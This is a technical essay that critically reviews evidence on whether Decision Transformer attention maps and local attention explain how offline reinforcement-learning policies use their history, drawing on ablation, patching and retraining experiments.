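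One could test a hopper policy the same way by planting a dependency in its training data. Suppose a controller mixes half of its torque from seven steps earlier into each new action. A DT trained on its recordings should benefit from attending to that old action, 20 columns from the diagonal. If attention in that cell stayed low in a model that had clearly learned the delay, the map would have failed on a control task with a known answer. If it was high across several random seeds, and low in a model trained on a controller without the delay, there would be better grounds for trusting maps of policies whose dependencies are unknown.

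## Measuring reliance by changing or removing the history

Anyone with a trained policy can change the past steps in its input and see whether the action changes. This tests the whole network, including the value vectors and residual connections that an attention map leaves out.

### Reliance as a difference between actions

Let $x_t$ be what the model receives about the present (the current state and return-to-go), $h$ the earlier steps in its window, and $h'$ an altered version of those steps. The model's reliance on whatever differs between $h$ and $h'$ is

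$$R = \mathbb{E}\big[\,d\big(\pi(x_t, h),\; \pi(x_t, h')\big)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ gives the model's action, $d$ is a distance between two actions (such as the squared difference in torques), and the average is over the situations tested.

The result depends on the choice of alternative history $h'$. A model that has learned the earlier two-policy dataset perfectly outputs 0.82 after a hard push, 0.11 after a gentler action, and 0.5 when given no earlier action. If the history contains a hard push, deleting it changes the output by 0.32, replacing it with a gentler action changes the output by 0.71, and replacing it with another hard push changes nothing. All three numbers are correct, so a claim about reliance has to specify the alternative history.

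Many edits also produce inputs unlike the training data, and a model can fail on those for reasons unrelated to the missing information.

### Shortening the context at run time

The easiest edit is to give the trained model fewer past timesteps, say 5 instead of 20, and compare its actions at the same states with each history length. The difference measures the combined influence of the 15 missing steps, however their information passes through the layers.

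A Decision Transformer (DT) suits tests that shorten the history because its training covers every context length from 1 to 20. A short window would be an unfamiliar input to a model trained only on full windows. DT's timestep markers also stay the same when the window shrinks, because they count from the start of the episode.

Removing one step at a time can understate how much the model relies on the history when steps are redundant, so it helps to remove steps in groups as well. In the two-policy example, two earlier hard pushes raise the prediction to 0.95 and one raises it to 0.82. Dropping either push lowers the prediction by only 0.13, but dropping both lowers it by 0.45.

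The way performance falls can also suggest what the model remembers. In *SimpleMemVLA*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the window of history available to a vision-language-action model, which controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. When the robot had to remember which cover hid a block of a given colour, the model failed once the moment of covering was outside the window. Success declined gradually in a task that required counting button presses, as completed presses dropped out of the window.

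### Blocking attention to chosen steps

One can also keep a step in the input but stop other tokens from attending to it by setting its scaled dot products to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for future tokens. This has side effects because the softmax then redistributes the step's attention weight among the remaining tokens.

In the first worked example, the token $s_2$ gave weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 to $s_1$, $a_1$ and itself, and the head's output was (1.03, 1.15). Blocking $a_1$ changes the other two weights to 0.12 and 0.88 and the output to (1.36, 0.88). The first component rises by a third, even though $a_1$'s value vector was (0, 2) and so contributed nothing to it. Setting the weight of $a_1$ to zero after the softmax avoids this and gives (1.03, 0.67), but the weights then add up to only 0.76, which never happens in training.

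Blocking an attention sink can hurt performance even more. Barbero and colleagues' language model performed far worse when they removed an opening marker. That marker was identical in every text, so a large effect doesn't prove that the removed token held useful information.

Blocking attention can also miss a step that the model relies on. In the three-layer T-maze, the cue travels from step 1 to step 50 through intermediate tokens. Blocking only the last token's attention to step 1 would change nothing, because the last token never attends that far back. Cutting a step off completely requires blocking attention to it from every later token in every layer.

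### Replacing the past with another trajectory's

Replacing past tokens with tokens from another trajectory keeps the window full and tests whether the content of the history matters. However, the two trajectories may not match where they join. When one hopper's past is attached to another hopper's present, the leg's angle may change abruptly within 0.008 seconds, and the model may react to that change rather than to the new history.

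Yin and colleagues dealt with this by adding controls. They held the current images, the robot's joint readings and the instruction fixed and edited only the earlier video. When they masked the frames that showed where the robot had covered the red block, the policy chose the wrong cover. Masking irrelevant frames had no effect. When they inserted frames from another run in which the red block went under a different cover, the policy chose that cover. Inserting frames from another run that showed the same cover did not change its choice.

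The most specific result came from a counting task, where masking one completed pick-and-place made the policy's count one too low, so it performed an extra pick. The policy had never seen videos edited this way in training, but general confusion would be unlikely to lower the count by exactly one.

#### Two pasts that lead to the same present

Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, avoid the join. They construct two complete histories that both follow the rules of the task and end in the same present, with identical images and internal controller state. In their Put Back task, a robot takes a block from one of two trays and must later return it to the same tray. By the time it decides, both trays are empty, so only the history shows which one is correct. Zhang et al. then sample an action from the policy under each history, using the same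 random seed.

They tested Mem-0, a policy that stores past observations in a memory bank:

| | Put Back | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of histories | 64 | 24 |
| Pairs in which the action changed | 64 | 24 |
| Average size of the change | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| Correct choices | 73% | 50% |
| Pairs correct in both directions and under every seed | 20 | 0 |

In Swap, the robot exchanges two identical blocks using three trays. The history changed every action, by slightly more than in Put Back, but it never changed which option the robot chose. By the formula for $R$, Mem-0 relies on its history about equally in both tasks, but the distance between two actions doesn't show whether it uses the history to choose correctly.

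Task success wasn't a good guide either. Mem-0 had completed all 20 of its qualifying episodes in Put Back, but in the paired test it was right only 11.5 per cent of the time for one of the four target positions, which accounted for most of its errors.

A single action can also come too early to show the effect of a changed history. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the memory bank partway through ordinary episodes of Put Back. At the earlier of two moments, the robot's next actions favoured neither target with either history. In all 24 continuations per history, though, it later went to the target that its history indicated. Restoring an episode's own history left almost every outcome unchanged, so the replacement itself didn't cause the effect.

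When a policy samples its actions, randomness can change them more than altering the history does. On a physical two-armed robot, changing the random seed altered the joint angles by 0.067 radians, while swapping the memories altered them by 0.008. A DT for the simulated bodies doesn't have this problem because it outputs one fixed action per input.

One could run a similar test on hopper-medium-expert by finding pairs of nearly identical states with similar RTGs, one from each of the two behaviour policies, and swapping their histories. If the torques moved towards those of the other policy, the model would be using its history to identify which policy was acting. The choice of states matters because a model may use its history only in some of them. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Liao and Cao, which found that stored history affected robot policies mainly when the current images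 were degraded.

### Switching attention off

Lawson and Qureshi set out to test whether models trained for different bodies can be merged by combining their parameters, and in the course of that work they removed the attention layers of trained Decision Transformers (DTs). They trained a standard-sized DT on the expert data for each of the three bodies and then exchanged parts between the models.

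Replacing a single attention layer with the same layer from another body's model reduced return little or not at all at any depth, averaged over the six possible pairings. Feed-forward layers were harder to exchange. The researchers then exchanged all the attention parameters at once, about a third of the transformer's 596,000 parameters. The halfcheetah and walker2d models could use each other's attention parameters with no loss of return. Exchanges involving hopper worked less well. When the hopper and halfcheetah models both used the average of their attention parameters, halfcheetah kept 98 per cent of its return and hopper kept 79 per cent.

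It looked as if the models had learned much the same attention. To find out how much they needed any, Lawson and Qureshi altered the attention parameters in three ways without retraining. They replaced them with random numbers, replaced them with "identity" parameters (weights of 1 and biases of 0), or removed attention entirely, so that information passed only along the residual connections. The normalised scores were:

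| Body | Data | Original | Removed | Random | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | Medium | 40.4 | 40.8 | 40.3 | 39.7 |
| | Expert | 89.9 | 90.1 | 90.1 | 89.9 |
| | Medium-expert | 88.6 | 41.5 | 41.0 | 41.2 |
| Walker2d | Medium | 75.3 | 74.3 | 74.1 | 76.2 |
| | Expert | 109.4 | 109.8 | 109.7 | 109.8 |
| | Medium-expert | 109.4 | 86.9 | 84.6 | 82.6 |
| Hopper | Medium | 76.4 | 52.2 | 52.2 | 52.6 |
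| | Expert | 108.8 | 68.8 | 67.1 | 67.9 |
| | Medium-expert | 108.3 | 74.1 | 77.2 | 66.8 |

The expert models for halfcheetah and walker2d score as well without attention as with it. This is enough to explain why their attention parameters could be swapped, so the swap is not evidence that their attention was similar.

On medium-expert data, the halfcheetah score falls to 41.5, close to the 40.4 of the model trained on medium data alone. Without attention, the model has only the current state to determine which of the two policies to imitate, and it apparently settles into running like the medium policy. The walker2d score is between its medium and expert scores.

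#### Attention also fetches the target return

These losses don't show that the models relied on the past, because attention also brings in the current RTG. A DT can depend heavily on attention even when it receives no history. Joseph Bloom analysed a one-layer model that receives only the current state and RTG and steers an agent through a grid world with moving obstacles. With an obstacle ahead and a high target return, the model almost never moved forward. When Bloom replaced the output of one of its two heads with that head's average output, the probability of moving forward rose to 0.9.

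One could separate the two roles in a hopper policy by leaving the current return-to-go (RTG) visible and blocking everything older. If the score stayed at its original level, the drop in Lawson and Qureshi's test would have come from the missing RTG.

#### What this means for the maps

The expert halfcheetah model produces three attention maps at every timestep, and each row adds up to 1, but the model performs just as well without the layers that produce those maps. Whether the maps look scattered or local therefore can't explain why such a model scores high or low.

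Kim and colleagues' filled triangle comes from hopper-medium, where Lawson and Qureshi's model lost 24 points, so attention does matter there. The test does not show whether the important part is the neighbouring RTG or the older steps that Kim and colleagues objected to.

#### Why an equal score doesn't mean equal actions

A return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and different actions can earn the same total. A halfcheetah could take shorter, quicker strides and cover the same distance. The policy also gets a new state at each timestep, so it can correct for a slightly different torque a moment later. The expert halfcheetah results of 89.9 and 90.1 could therefore be this close even if the actions differed at every step.

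Conversely, a small error at a bad moment can end a hopper episode early and reduce the reward by hundreds of points. This sensitivity may explain part of hopper's large loss, although walker2d can also fall and often loses no reward.

A more direct measure is the average difference between the torques computed with and without attention at each state the original policy visits. Lawson and Qureshi report only returns. They also seem to have tested one trained model per dataset. Their hopper-medium model scored 76.4 before any change, against 67.6 for Chen and colleagues' model, so training runs of the same design can differ by a good deal.

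#### The choice of replacement

The three replacements give similar results in Lawson and Qureshi's table, but their effects can differ. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in *Is Mamba Compatible with Trajectory Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning?* on a policy built on Mamba, the sequence model whose "hidden attention" can be written as a matrix. Using random parameters or parameters from another body reduced the score markedly, but the policy kept some of its performance when the parameters were set to zero.

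Dai and colleagues conclude that hidden attention is crucial to their model. Zeroing supports this to some extent, since it stops the model from processing any history. The random and exchanged parameters are weaker evidence because, besides removing information, they add a meaningless vector to the residual connection, which the rest of the network then has to process. Small random parameters would add little, which may be why random attention and no attention gave such similar results in the DT.

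### Patching activations inside the model

Activation patching shows where in the network a past event has its effect. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies an internal vector from one run into the other, and measures how far the output moves. If $D$ is the model's preference for one action over another, the share restored is

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

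A value of 1 means the copied vector carries the whole difference between the two runs, and 0 means it carries none.

In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, Bloom applied this to MemoryDT, a DT with three layers, eight heads per layer and a context of nine timesteps. The agent sees a key or a ball next to its starting point, walks down a corridor and must turn towards the matching object at the end. On the direct route it sees the first object only once, so the correct turn depends on that observation.

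In one example with a target return of 0, the model hardly favored either direction when the first object was a key ($D = -0.07$) and strongly favored right when it was a ball ($D = -8.28$). Patching showed that this information moves directly from the first observation's token to the current observation's token, from which the model predicts its turn. A first-layer attention map also shows observation tokens attending to the first observation. In this example, the past step has both a large attention weight and a causal effect, in a task that requires that step.

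Bloom could only guess at the function of some bright cells in the same map, such as those where actions attend to earlier actions. When the RTGs were patched, one feed-forward network restored 0.87 of the difference and the next restored none of it, which Bloom thought might be a mistake. Patching mixes activations from two runs in a combination that never occurs in training, so the later layers may respond to the mismatch.

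*Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* narrows the test to a single fact. Swapping the key for a ball in the first observation reversed the model's preference for left or right at the end of the corridor. Bloom and a collaborator then left the original object in place and added two decoys of the other kind, at positions where the agent would see the object if it stood elsewhere in the grid. In most cases, the decoys produced 80 to 90 per cent of the effect of a real swap.

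No real observation contains three such objects, yet the model responded almost as if it had seen the opposite instruction. This response was traced to one direction in the space of observation vectors that separates keys from balls, and changing the vector along that direction had a similar effect. In one arrangement of the objects, when the target return was high, reversing the direction didn't reverse the model's preference, so the model hadn't learned the rule perfectly.

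Yin and colleagues ran a related test on their robot policy. The policy first writes a sentence about its current subtask, and the video history can affect the actions only through the internal vectors for that sentence. When the internal vectors and the word embeddings came from different sources, the robot's behaviour followed the internal vectors, so the words alone didn't carry the memory.

### Retraining without the history

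The remaining test is to train a new model without the history. This avoids giving a model inputs unlike its training data, but it shows whether a model can do well without the history, not whether the original model used it.

Chen and colleagues retrained their DT with a context of one timestep on four Atari games:

| Game | Full context (30 steps, 50 for Pong) | One step |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 73.9 |
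| Qbert | 15.1 | 13.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 0.6 |

The difference in Qbert is far smaller than the spread between runs, but the others are large. This surprised Chen and colleagues because each state already contained several successive screen images, which researchers usually consider enough. They suggested that the context helps the model identify which policy produced the actions, or improves training.

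A window of 30 timesteps trains the model on 30 action predictions, while a window of one trains it on only one. Unless the researchers compensate, the model without history therefore also gets less training from each window.

Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, provides evidence that training can be the problem. Takagi trained larger DTs with the architecture of GPT-2 on the medium datasets, starting either from random parameters or from those of the trained language model:

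| Body | Random start, $K=20$ | Random start, $K=1$ | GPT-2 start, $K=20$ | GPT-2 start, $K=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 67.7 | −0.2 | 79.5 | 83.7 |
| Halfcheetah | 48.6 | 49.0 | 48.4 | 47.7 |
| Walker2d | 71.0 | 69.1 | 71.2 | 69.0 |

With only the current timestep as input, the hopper-medium model that started from GPT-2 scored 83.7, so the current state and RTG contain enough information to do well. The randomly initialised model did no better than random actions with the same input. It must have failed to learn how to use that information, so its result alone doesn't show that the task requires memory.

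Takagi suggests a different explanation, that pretraining on language gave the model "context-like information". But GPT-2 can't have learned from text what this particular hopper did a moment ago. Another of Takagi's experiments also suggests that pretraining made the model easier to train. Transplanting almost any single layer from GPT-2 into the randomly initialised model made it learn faster without history. Takagi used only one random seed, so the complete failure on hopper may not be typical.

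For hopper-medium, the three tests give different results. The score falls from 76.4 to 52.2 when attention is removed at run time and to about zero when a randomly initialised model is trained without history, but it doesn't fall when a pretrained model is trained without history. The results are compatible because the first test concerns what one trained model depends on, while the other two concern what a new model can learn.

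The same distinction applies when researchers add history. *HAMLET* (Koo, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gave an existing robot policy a trained module that summarises past timesteps. On real tasks that depend on history, average success rose to 76.4 per cent. The paper reports this as 47.2 per cent above the original policy. The added history helped, but the success rate doesn't show which past moments affected a given decision.

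A model can also rely on history that harms it. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of robot policies, recommends adding history only when a task needs it, partly because a long history can teach a policy to use cues that don't cause the correct action. For example, a driving model that copies its previous action at a traffic light would improve if retrained without that input. The retrained model's score alone would make the previous action look dispensable, even though the original model relied on it almost entirely.

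## Whether more local attention explains better performance

A policy may rely on old steps without performing any worse. The last premise of the critics' argument is that this reliance does hurt performance, and that a modified model scores better because its attention has become more local. The published evidence comes mostly from comparisons between models that differ in their attention maps and scores, but also in other ways that could have raised the scores.

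### DDT's maps and scores

On both hopper and halfcheetah, the weights of DDT, the variant that keeps returns-to-go (RTGs) out of the token sequence, lay closer to the diagonal than the DT's. The scores that Wang and colleagues report moved much less evenly. The middle column below is a DT whose mask blocks every RTG except the latest:

| Dataset | DT | DT with old RTGs masked | DDT |
|---|---|---|---|
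| Hopper-medium | 68.3 | 69.1 | 99.4 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 83.1 | 82.7 | 92.5 |
| Hopper-medium-expert | 106.8 | 107.7 | 111.1 |
| Walker2d-medium | 74.3 | 74.1 | 78.6 |
| Walker2d-medium-replay | 66.9 | 67.2 | 77.6 |
| Walker2d-medium-expert | 108.6 | 107.9 | 109.5 |
| Halfcheetah-medium | 42.5 | 43.2 | 43.0 |
| Halfcheetah-medium-replay | 36.2 | 36.6 | 37.8 |
| Halfcheetah-medium-expert | 88.1 | 89.6 | 94.2 |

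DDT gains 31.1 points on hopper-medium and 0.5 on halfcheetah-medium. Hopper-medium alone accounts for 45 per cent of the total gain over the nine datasets. Wang and colleagues don't name the dataset behind each map, so readers can't match a map to a particular result.

Halfcheetah-medium may be a weak test of the locality explanation because it leaves DT variants little room for improvement. None of those in the comparison scores above 43.9, although a method that also learns the value of actions reaches 48.3. Hopper-medium leaves a lot of room, but changes other than more local attention also raise scores there. VDT, a DT guided by a learned value function, scores 98.3, almost the same as DDT.

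Masking the old RTGs tests whether they were the problem. It raises the average score by only 0.4 points, compared with 7.7 for DDT. On hopper-medium, it recovers 0.8 of the 31.1 points, so removing redundant inputs isn't enough.

The mask may not remove the old RTGs completely, though. In training, the model uses each earlier state and its RTG to predict that step's action. From the second layer on, the current state could therefore get information about an old RTG by attending to the earlier state. DDT prevents this because it adds RTGs only after the attention layers. Wang and colleagues also show no attention map for the masked model, so it is unknown whether its attention became more local without its score improving.

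### A different route for the target return

*Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) divides the DT's potential contributions into conditioning on the return-to-go (RTG) and modelling long-range dependencies through attention. DDT changes both by shortening the sequence and giving the current RTG a new way to influence the action.

A DT's current state has to fetch the RTG through attention. DDT skips this step, because adaptive layer normalisation (adaLN) applies the RTG directly to the output vector $h$:

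$$\tilde{h} = \big(1 + \gamma(\hat{R}_t)\big) \odot \text{LN}(h) + \beta(\hat{R}_t)$$

Here LN is ordinary layer normalisation, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component. A single linear layer computes the 128 scaling factors $\gamma$ and the 128 shifts $\beta$ from the RTG. The target return can therefore rescale every component of the vector, whatever the attention weights are.

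When Wang and colleagues replaced the linear conditioning layer with a two-layer network, the score on hopper-medium fell from 99.4 to 90.3, while the score on halfcheetah-medium hardly changed (43.0 to 42.9). Both versions feed the same tokens to their attention layers. Training could still have led the two versions to attend differently, but the simpler explanation is that the conditioning layer itself affects the score.

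Kim and colleagues found something similar in Decision ConvFormer (DC), which replaces attention with short filters. When they set the return-to-go inputs, which specify the target return, to zero at run time on hopper-medium, DC's score dropped by more than 40 per cent, but the Decision Transformer's (DT's) dropped only slightly. If the DT barely responds to its target return, a design that gives the target more influence could score better whether or not its attention is local.

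This could also explain the uneven gains. A hopper episode ends when the hopper falls, so recorded returns can vary widely even under one policy, and setting a high target can favour the better behaviour. A halfcheetah episode doesn't end with a fall, so returns probably vary less and setting a high target makes less difference. Neither group tested this explanation.

One could separate the two causes by keeping the old RTGs in the sequence and adding adaLN for the current one. If that model scored near 99 on hopper-medium with a scattered attention map, adaLN would explain the gain. If it stayed near 68, the gain would depend on removing the old RTGs.

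### DT-JEPA's four variants

Ni and colleagues come closer to such a test because they vary the guiding signal separately from how it enters the model. These are the four variants in order of how local their halfcheetah maps look, with their scores:

| Variant | Halfcheetah | Average over four bodies |
|---|---|---|
| DT | 72.3 | 66.6 |
| RTG-AdaLN | 71.9 | 68.8 |
| JEPA-Token | 87.9 | 83.0 |
| DT-JEPA | 91.2 | 87.3 |

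The average scores rise as the attention maps become more local. But on halfcheetah, the only body with published maps, the first change, moving the return-to-go (RTG) from a token to adaptive layer normalization (adaLN), made attention more local and lowered the score by 0.4.

The large gain comes from replacing the RTG with a predicted future, which raises the halfcheetah score by 15.6 points when both signals enter as tokens. The scores come from tasks whose rewards the models hadn't seen in pretraining (running forward, running backward and jumping). The replacement helps here because a prediction of how the body will move can remain useful when the reward changes, whereas a return has meaning only for a particular reward.

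The attention maps and the scores also come from different settings. Ni and colleagues mapped attention on halfcheetah-medium-replay, but the scores come from models trained further on the new tasks, and that training could have changed the attention.

Adding adaLN to PDT, an existing model that conditions on an encoding of the future, raised its average score only from 76.0 to 77.1. In the paper's own model, removing the critic, a network that estimates the long-term value of actions during the further training, lowered the average score by 6.9 points. That is more than the 4.3 points gained by moving the predicted future from a token to adaLN. Because another component can change the score this much, it is hard to attribute a model's performance to the one that produces a readable attention map.

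*Multi-Objective Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits a different change in the map. It contrasts the DT's uniform attention on walker2d with that of its own models, which focus on different tokens in different layers, and interprets this variety, rather than closeness to the diagonal, as more efficient use of attention. If either pattern can be called efficient once a model has improved, the map is a weak test of which past steps the model relies on.

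### What the local filters show

Decision ConvFormer offers stronger support for locality, since its design imposes it. Kim and colleagues' scores for the locomotion tasks, averaged over five random seeds, are:

| Dataset | DT | DC |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-medium | 68.4 | 92.5 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 85.6 | 94.2 |
| Hopper-medium-expert | 109.6 | 110.4 |
| Walker2d-medium | 75.5 | 79.2 |
| Walker2d-medium-replay | 71.2 | 76.6 |
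| Walker2d-medium-expert | 109.3 | 109.6 |
| Halfcheetah-medium | 42.6 | 43.0 |
| Halfcheetah-medium-replay | 37.0 | 41.3 |
| Halfcheetah-medium-expert | 88.8 | 93.0 |

DC performs best on every dataset, and it keeps most of its advantage when RTGs, states and actions share one set of filters instead of having separate ones. This simpler version still scored 88.3 on hopper-medium. Mixing nearby tokens with fixed weights is a good design for these tasks.

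However, the size of the gain depends heavily on the number of components in each token. With 256 components, the number Kim and colleagues used for hopper-medium, DC's advantage over the DT was 24.1 points. With 128, DC scored 69.7 and the DT 63.1, an advantage of only 6.6 points, although the filters were just as local. This also fits poorly with their suggestion that DC does better because it is less complex, since the more complex DC has the larger advantage.

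The reported result is also the best from six target returns, some of them up to 20 times the usual target. DC handles targets higher than any return in the recordings better than the DT does, so this procedure favours DC for a reason that isn't obviously related to locality.

#### Longer filters and longer windows

Kim and colleagues varied the filter length and the context length $K$ on hopper-medium. A six-token filter reaches back five tokens, so DC's three layers together reach back 15 tokens, or five timesteps.

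| Tokens per filter | Reach of three layers | $K=8$ | $K=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 timesteps back | 83.5 | 90.1 |
| 6 | 5 timesteps back | 92.5 | 94.2 |
| 30 | The whole window | not tested | 93.5 |

The shortest filters score worst. With filters of 30 tokens, DC can use the entire history and loses only 0.7 points. Those long filters may have learned to put most of their weight on recent tokens, but the design doesn't require this. Most of DC's advantage over the DT therefore doesn't require a strict limit on how far back the filters reach.

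With three-token filters, raising $K$ from 8 to 20 improved the score by 6.6 points, even though the prediction can't use anything more than two timesteps old at either window length. The longer window may have helped training instead, since each window then trains the model on 20 action predictions rather than 8, and a smaller share of them have a truncated history. Some of the difference may also be chance variation between runs.

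This matters for the main evidence against locality, which is that a DT gets worse with a shorter context. Averaged over the medium and medium-replay data, its scores were:

| Body | DT, $K=20$ | DT, $K=8$ | DT, $K=2$ | DC, $K=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 77.0 | 74.8 | 72.5 | 93.4 |
| Walker2d | 73.4 | 72.5 | 71.6 | 77.9 |
| Halfcheetah | 39.8 | 39.3 | 39.4 | 42.2 |

With $K=2$, the current state can attend to only five tokens, so its attention has to be local. If scattered attention over old steps were holding the DT back, this restriction should have helped, but the hopper score fell by 4.5 points. This counts against the claim that forcing attention to be local is enough to improve performance. It doesn't establish that the DT was making good use of the old steps, because the filter experiment suggests that a short window can lower a score through its effect on training alone.

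RvS uses no history. It is a two-layer network that receives only the current state and a target return. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, it averages 71.7 over the nine locomotion datasets, below DT at 76.4 and DC at 82.2. Complete locality evidently doesn't guarantee a good score, although RvS differs from both models in much more than its access to history.

#### Which model uses its past states?

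Kim and colleagues also zeroed the past states while leaving the current one intact. DC's score fell by more than 40 per cent, while the DT's fell only slightly. By this measure, DC, with its local filters, depends far more on its history than the DT, whose attention map is a filled triangle.

Zeroed states are unlike normal inputs, and DC's fixed filters can't give them less weight, so the test may exaggerate DC's normal reliance on the past. Still, DC didn't succeed by learning that past states are unnecessary, as the strict version of the Markov argument would predict. Zeroing past actions made no difference to DC. On hopper-medium-replay, training without past actions raised DC's score from 88.7 to 94.2 and DT's from 82.2 to 85.6. The most recent action is among the nearest tokens to the current state, so a token can be nearby without being useful.

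### Markov heads

The experiments so far do not show whether local attention within a transformer can itself improve a score. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) addressed this question in their work on Markov heads. They took the language model GPT-2 and trained it further on recorded trajectories. It scored 77.9 on hopper-medium, compared with 67.4 for a DT that started from random parameters. They attribute much of this advantage to a few attention heads that GPT-2 already had.

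Their definition concerns the matrix $A = W^Q (W^K)^T$, which determines how a head compares tokens. A head is a Markov head if every entry on the diagonal of $A$ is positive and

$$\frac{\text{mean of } |A_{ii}|}{\text{mean of } |A_{ij}| \text{ for } i \ne j} > r$$

They set $r=8$. This diagonal is in the weight matrix, not the attention map, although a dominant diagonal in the matrix tends to brighten the map's diagonal too.

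#### Why the ratio isn't enough

Scaling every entry of $A$ equally leaves the ratio of diagonal to off-diagonal entries unchanged, but it changes the attention weights because softmax depends on the size of its inputs. Suppose $A$ has 64 rows and columns, with diagonal entries of 0.08 and other entries averaging 0.01 in size, a ratio of 8. For a token with independent random components of variance 1, the expected dot product with itself is the sum of the diagonal, 5.12, which becomes 0.64 after dividing by $\sqrt{64}$. If the dot products with the other 58 tokens are all zero, the token gives itself 3 per cent of its attention, not much more than the uniform 1.7 per cent.

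Tripling the length of every token vector increases the scaled dot product ninefold, to 5.76, and makes the token's attention weight on itself about 85 per cent, even though the matrix and its ratio haven't changed.

Zhao and colleagues derive their threshold by putting the average sizes of the matrix entries directly into a softmax. Calling the diagonal average $m$, the other average $n$ and the number of rows $d$, they require

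$$\frac{e^m}{e^m + (d-1)e^n} \ge \frac{1}{2}$$

and conclude that $r$ must exceed $\ln(d-1) + 1$, which is about 5.1 for $d=64$. But solving the inequality gives $r \ge 1 + \ln(d-1)/n$, so their answer holds only if $n=1$. They report that $n$ is in fact around 0.01, which would require a ratio above 400. Even that wouldn't settle the matter, because an attention head applies softmax to dot products between tokens, not to the entries of $A$.

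The attention maps are therefore the stronger evidence. Three heads in GPT-2's first layer (1, 5 and 10) meet the definition. They attended strongly to the diagonal before any training on hopper, even with random input vectors, so their local attention couldn't reflect the task's structure.

The same three heads still met the definition of a Markov head after training on the recordings. Zhao and colleagues also prove that a Markov head remains one for a limited number of training steps, and argue that ordinary settings easily satisfy the proof's conditions. They estimate the size of each step by multiplying the learning rate by the size of the gradient. But they trained with Adam, which rescales gradients and can take much larger steps than this estimate, so the check on the trained model is more convincing than the theorem.

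#### Removing and weakening the heads

To measure each head's importance, Zhao and colleagues replaced its output with zeros and recorded how much the predicted action changed. On hopper-medium, zeroing the Markov heads had the largest effects. This shows that the action depends on these heads, but not that it depends on recent history. A head that gives nearly all its weight to the current state mainly applies another learned transformation to that state. It adds little information from other timesteps or the target return.

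Next, they added a gate that multiplies each head's output by a learned weight, with the weights adding up to 1. On hopper-medium, the three Markov heads received a combined weight of 0.488, about twice an equal share. A penalty in the training loss then pushed this down to 0.184. They also tried starting from CLIP's text encoder and from GPT-J, two other models pretrained on text whose attention layers don't have the Markov structure:

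| Starting point | Hopper-medium | Walker2d-medium |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 67.4 | 74.3 |
| GPT-2 | 77.9 | 77.1 |
| GPT-2 with gated heads | 77.4 | 79.9 |
| GPT-2 with gated heads and the penalty | 70.8 | 73.3 |
| CLIP text encoder | 66.9 | 74.2 |
| GPT-J | 71.6 | 74.8 |

The penalty removes most of GPT-2's advantage on hopper-medium and all of it on walker2d-medium. This is the best evidence that locally attending heads can help, because the penalised model has the same design and starts from the same pretrained weights as the unpenalised one.

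But the penalty doesn't isolate locality, because it suppresses everything those heads do, including how their value matrices transform the current state. Penalising three other heads would show whether any equally strong interference with the gate lowers the score, but no such control is reported. The comparisons of GPT-2 with CLIP and GPT-J are weaker evidence because the models differ in their training as well as their heads.

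Early in training on hopper-medium, the GPT-2 model's attention weights are already distributed similarly to those of a well-trained DT, so the pretrained heads may give the model an early advantage. But if the DT eventually reaches a similar distribution, locality alone can't explain why the DT still scores 10 points lower.

#### The same heads in a maze

Zhao and colleagues then tested the models on PointMaze, where a point mass has to reach a goal from a random starting position. It observes its own position and the goal's, but not the walls. They expected this task to reward a longer memory. In the large maze, the average number of steps to the goal was as follows, with fewer being better:

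| Model | Steps |
|---|---|
| CQL | 162 |
| DT | 195 |
| GPT-2 with gated heads | 203 |
| GPT-2 | 257 |
| Decision ConvFormer | 288 |

Both models with a strong local bias did badly. The gate recovered most of the performance GPT-2 had lost. As the context grew from 10 to 50 timesteps, the gate reduced the Markov heads' combined weight from 0.397 to 0.167, and the number of steps fell from 236 to 203. On hopper-medium, the same increase in context reduced their weight only from 0.505 to 0.440, and the score barely changed.

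These results fit the view that the maze requires history, but CQL's result fits it less well. CQL was the fastest, even though it learns the value of actions and, in its standard form, chooses them from the current observation alone. Each maze has a fixed layout, so a policy can store the positions of the walls in its parameters instead of working them out again in every episode. History may have helped the DT mainly to imitate the recordings. If those came from D4RL's waypoint controller, the recorded actions depended on the controller's memory, which can't be read from the current position.

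Zeroing the Markov heads' outputs strongly changed the predicted actions in the maze too. The model relied on these heads both in hopper, where it did better than a DT, and in the maze, where it took about a third longer to reach the goal. The heads attended locally in both tasks because of matrices left over from GPT-2's training on text. So local attention can improve a hopper policy's score without being evidence that the policy has learned that hopper is Markovian.
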